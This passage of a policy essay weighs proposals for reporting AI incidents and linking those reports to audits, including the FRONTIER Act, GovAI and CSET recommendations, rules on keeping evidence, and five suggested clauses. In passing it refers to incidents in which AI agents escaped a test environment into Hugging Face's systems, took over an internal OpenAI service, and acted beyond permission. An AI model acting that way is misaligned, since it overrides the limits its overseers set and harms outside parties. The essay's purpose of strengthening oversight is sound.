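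Such a filter needs careful wording. Some US states used to exempt thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, so companies did not report these thefts even when the attacker had also taken the key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. A developer could similarly exploit the near-miss rule by crediting a safeguard that had played only a small part. An auditor with access to the full list could challenge the claim.

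### Incidents during tests and internal use

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends that reporting duties cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Several of the year's most informative incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, happened during these activities.

Developers reasonably object to a duty to report all bad behaviour found in testing, because safety researchers provoke such behaviour on purpose. The duty could expose unpublished work and give companies a reason to test less. The AI Incident Reporting Act therefore exempts behaviour that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to provoke it. The exemption applies only if the model is not in production and the behaviour does not suggest that the model would act similarly in real use. But the bill requires reports of certain capabilities,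 such as an ability to speed up serious cyberattacks. Many new frontier models may have that ability, so the authority could receive a report with almost every release.

A simpler test would be whether the model affected a system that the developer does not control. This would cover the Hugging Face breach, the German wiki and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Reporting such events would reveal little confidential research, because an outsider already has evidence of them. The test would not cover OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal services. That discovery was a clear warning of what came a few days later, so developers should at least keep records of such events for their auditors.

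### Independent investigation

Somebody other than the developer should investigate the most serious incidents. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.

Such investigations are expensive, and they require a company to show outsiders its logs, security flaws and perhaps unreleased models. Both problems are manageable if the agency investigates only a few cases a year and its staff work on the company's premises under strict secrecy rules. Investigators examine air accidents even though these also involve trade secrets and sometimes military technology.

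A lack of political support could be a greater danger to an AI investigation agency than cost. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, loosely modelled on the NTSB. The board published a detailed account of an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, but it had no power to compel evidence and no law protecting it. The government disbanded the board in January 2025, while it was investigating a major breach of telephone networks. An AI investigation agency would be safer if Congress created it and gave it subpoena power.

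Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes sending independent evaluators into AI companies instead of government officials. He argues that evaluators have expertise the government lacks, can work with whichever department is put in charge of AI, and are less intrusive than officials. However, evaluators who depend on good relations with a developer might go easy on it. Leicht argues that this risk is greater today, when developers can choose whether to be evaluated, and that a government mandate would let evaluators be more critical. That is plausible, but a mandate would not stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company. Leicht accepts that the government would have to supervise the evaluators.

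### Protection for companies and people who report candidly

Fear of legal trouble is one of the most common reasons for not reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. However, this protection could let a company admit to serious wrongdoing and escape responsibility for it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would bar courts from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Victims and prosecutors could still prove their case with information they obtained independently, such as emails or witness statements. The government could also use the report to penalise a breach of the reporting duty, so a company that left out the worst part of an accident, as Cruise did, would have no immunity for the omission.

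A more troubling clause in the bill bars federal, state and local governments from using the information "to regulate" the developer, except to prevent risks to public safety or national security. If a report revealed a weak safeguard, lawyers could argue for years about whether a regulator may demand a stronger one. Legislators could remove this ban and still keep the protection in court.

GovAI suggests testing such protections in a pilot first. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), combines them with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and adds that approved auditors could help detect such misreporting. That combination seems the most promising, because an auditor can compare a company's report with the original logs to find out whether the company was candid.

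### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

GovAI wants the law to specify what data frontier developers must preserve, because routine deletion can otherwise destroy evidence. Wei and Heim warn that companies may also write less down if they expect the documents to appear in a lawsuit.

Privacy is a serious objection, since chatbot logs contain people's medical worries, family disputes and business plans. A long retention period for everything would create a tempting target for thieves and for anyone with a court order. But an investigator does not need every kind of record for the same length of time, so the rule could distinguish between them:

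- Versions, settings, system prompts and permissions usually contain little personal data. Companies could keep them for years.
- Logs from tests and internal use rarely involve customers. A year would be a sensible minimum, because Anthropic took seven months to find one of its incidents.
- Customer conversations need the shortest period. The company would stop deleting the relevant ones as soon as it learned of an incident.

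This arrangement would still lose some evidence when a customer complains late. A company could reduce the loss by keeping a record of what its agents did, such as payments and error messages, for longer than the conversations. In the dental clinics case, that record would have shown the refused request, the empty list and the payment.

### Letting auditors read incident files

The risks of sharing incident files with auditors justify strict conditions on access but not a complete ban, since auditors of medical device companies already read confidential complaints. Incident files can describe flaws that an attacker could still exploit, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. An evaluator may also work for several competing developers. Conditions could include reading the files on the company's premises and waiting to see technical details until the company has repaired the flaw.

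The conditions must still leave the auditor with enough evidence to defend a finding. A fair compromise would let the auditor keep file numbers, dates and notes on the relevant tests, and require the company to preserve the originals until the next audit. Auditors could also warn evaluators elsewhere about a type of failure without naming the company or describing how to exploit the failure.

Giving auditors this access could be useful even if a government already receives the reports. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without compulsory third-party verification, California risks enforcing its law only in fairly egregious cases. An auditor inside the company could also see information that the developer chose not to send to the state's emergency office.

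### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four other members of the House. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer:

| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or begun to | Report critical safety incidents; publish a transparency report with each new model |
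| "Large": also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; register with the government |
| "Very large": over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The four kinds of critical safety incident resemble those in the state laws, except that a developer would have to report unauthorised access to its model's weights, and any loss of control of a model, even if no one was hurt. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI and a regulator could still have disagreed about whether the Hugging Face breach qualified. A definition that includes any escape from a test environment into someone else's systems would settle such cases.

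The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks whether the company follows its own framework, so the auditor has the same argument for seeing the incident files. The verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the company's precautions are good enough. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would have access to unredacted materials and records at any time. The *FRONTIER Act* page by PRIA, a service that summarises bills, adds that these assessments would take place at least every six months.

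The bill's licensing rules link incidents to audits. The government would revoke a verification organisation's licence if models it had verified proved to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The organisation could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. A serious incident could therefore put the organisation out of business, which gives it a strong reason to read incident files carefully. That risk might also make good organisations reluctant to take on the riskiest developers.

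This system addresses only catastrophic risk. The verification organisation assesses whether a model's benefits outweigh that risk, so it would have little reason to examine biased hiring decisions or dangerous personal advice. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for incident reporting, audits or transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of that clause. If Congress passed the bill and the new federal office proved weak, the states could not easily make up for it.

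The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. OpenAI has endorsed the plan, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

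### How the other packages compare

CSET's proposal, by Dixon and Frase, is the broadest. Organisations would have to report certain incidents and could report others voluntarily, and members of the public and journalists could also file reports. All three channels would use the same standard set of information. Dixon and Frase draw on experience in healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare, and in transport, where investigation boards helped improve safety. CSET also recommends exploring automatic collection of technical data. An auditor would benefit from the agency's published findings but would get no right to see a company's own files.

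Five of GovAI's seven recommendations concern near misses, internal use, independent investigation, data preservation and protection for candid reporters. The other two are new. GovAI recommends that developers make it easier to identify whose agent took an action, which would have helped Hugging Face. It also recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, and having someone check that they do and share the lessons across the industry. This last recommendation comes closest to changing future tests, but none of the seven gives auditors access to incident files.

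The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, discusses how to make California's existing law work. Singer and colleagues support letting companies design their own safety practices, as long as government bodies can verify what the companies say. They want California to decide early how to sort incoming information about incidents, and to strengthen the organisations that assess frontier models. Sorting matters for audits because somebody in the state office has to recognise when an incident report casts doubt on a published safety claim. That person also needs a way to request a new assessment, or the incident report will not be acted on.

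Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would face mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside their companies, and the government could block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An evaluator who works inside a company for months would probably hear about incidents, but the law would still need to specify which records the evaluator may demand.

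David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation in its own favour, often by imposing costs that small competitors cannot bear. The suspicion is fair, because Anthropic can afford to comply with rules that would ruin a start-up. A legislator can test it by looking at who has to pay. The FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, so they would hardly affect a small competitor. Capture is a greater risk if a few large developers define what counts as an incident or choose their own auditors.

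| Proposal | Who reports | Who investigates | How incidents could reach an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Organisations, volunteers and the public | A new independent agency | Published findings |
| GovAI | Frontier developers | Independent investigators, for serious cases | Shared lessons and checks on corrections |
| Singer and colleagues | Frontier developers, under California's law | Government bodies verify companies' claims | Sorted reports and stronger assessors |
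| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | No dedicated agency | Verifiers' access to records; licences that depend on results |
| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Evaluators inside companies | Direct contact with staff and systems |

### The case for lighter rules

Opponents of a new reporting system can point out that regulators already cover much of AI. The FDA understands medical software, and NHTSA understands cars, better than a general AI office would. New reporting duties could also duplicate existing ones. Wei and Heim found that 22 US federal agencies have created at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A single office could avoid this by forwarding reports to the right agency, as the US Coast Guard's response centre does for spills and rail accidents.

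Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reporting does not necessarily need a large new agency or budget, and that a government can start small and expand. The reports would then show where existing rules leave gaps, so legislators could fill only those.

Liability could make some reporting rules unnecessary. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for it, and insurers could refuse to cover companies that do not keep incident records or allow audits. Courts might also order safeguards. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is seeking to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

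Liability works best when victims know what happened and can prove it. An applicant whom the CV-screening tool rejects unfairly probably never finds out. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public, so others may learn nothing even from a successful claim. Insurers would also need incident data to set their prices, and for many AI products those data do not yet exist. A reporting duty could therefore make both liability and insurance work better.

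Companies can also share information voluntarily. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and it is unclear how developers use it. In September 2026, leading AI executives also signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump. Voluntary schemes can start quickly, but auditors cannot require members to show them what they shared.

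The lighter approach is strongest for products that already have a capable regulator and weakest for general chatbots and agents, which are used in many industries and often harm people who don't know an AI system was involved.

### Open models and everyday products

Most of these proposals, apart from CSET's, target frontier developers. Matias and Zhang argue that such rules miss much of the risk, because the computing power used to train a model is a poor predictor of what an agent built on it can do. By early 2026, people had released and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Half of the downloaded tools were for use in unrestricted environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many served finance and business.

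Matias and Zhang would instead base duties on how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has. The dental clinics' purchasing agent deserves attention by that measure because it can spend money without asking anyone. Its provider would probably have no duty under a rule based on training compute. The AI Incident Reporting Act is partly consistent with this proposal. It lets the government set thresholds by capability, and it can cover a company that substantially modifies someone else's model.

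Open models are harder to deal with because their developers usually have no logs of how they are used. A reporting duty therefore has to fall on the companies that build products with these models or use them at work. Criminals who run open models at home will not report incidents, so victims, security companies and the police would have to supply that information.

Extending the rules to thousands of small companies would add costs, and Matias and Zhang accept that the cost of reporting matters. They propose shared infrastructure to make reporting cheaper, common standards for describing and analysing incidents, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. The law could reasonably require only a short form from a small company, and both a form and a yearly audit from a company whose agents move large sums of money. These duties would then depend on what could go wrong, though officials would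 find that harder to assess than a single threshold for computing power.

### Five clauses that would join reports to audits

The following clauses combine elements of the proposals with practice in older industries. No single proposal contains all of them. They would apply to providers whose systems can spend money, act on other people's computers, or seriously affect someone's health, work or rights.

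1. **Record.** The provider keeps a dated list of every incident, near miss and serious complaint, and notes why it did or did not report each one.
2. **Report.** The provider tells the authority, within a fixed number of days, when its system causes a listed harm, acts without permission on someone else's system, or avoids either only by luck. This includes events during tests and internal use.
3. **Preserve.** Once the provider learns of such an event, it stops deleting the relevant logs and records the exact version and settings of the system.
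4. **Show.** The auditor receives the full list, chooses which files to read and may keep notes, under a duty of secrecy.
5. **Answer.** For each serious failure, the auditor states which earlier test covered it, whether the earlier conclusion still holds, and which test the auditor has added or changed. A severe incident starts this review immediately.

The first clause comes from medical device rules, and the second and third draw on GovAI and the AI Incident Reporting Act. The fourth resembles the access that the FRONTIER Act gives verification organisations. The fifth has the least support in existing proposals, although it follows from the event-triggered reviews that Brundage and colleagues recommend. An investigation agency and legal protection for people who report candidly would improve the files, but auditors could start using incident data without either.

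Before the first audits begin in 2028, Illinois could adopt much of this with a short amendment that extends its yearly audit to the law's reporting duty. Customers of companies that no frontier law covers can use contracts to get similar terms without new legislation. The dental clinics, for example, could include the first, third and fourth clauses in their next contract for a purchasing agent.
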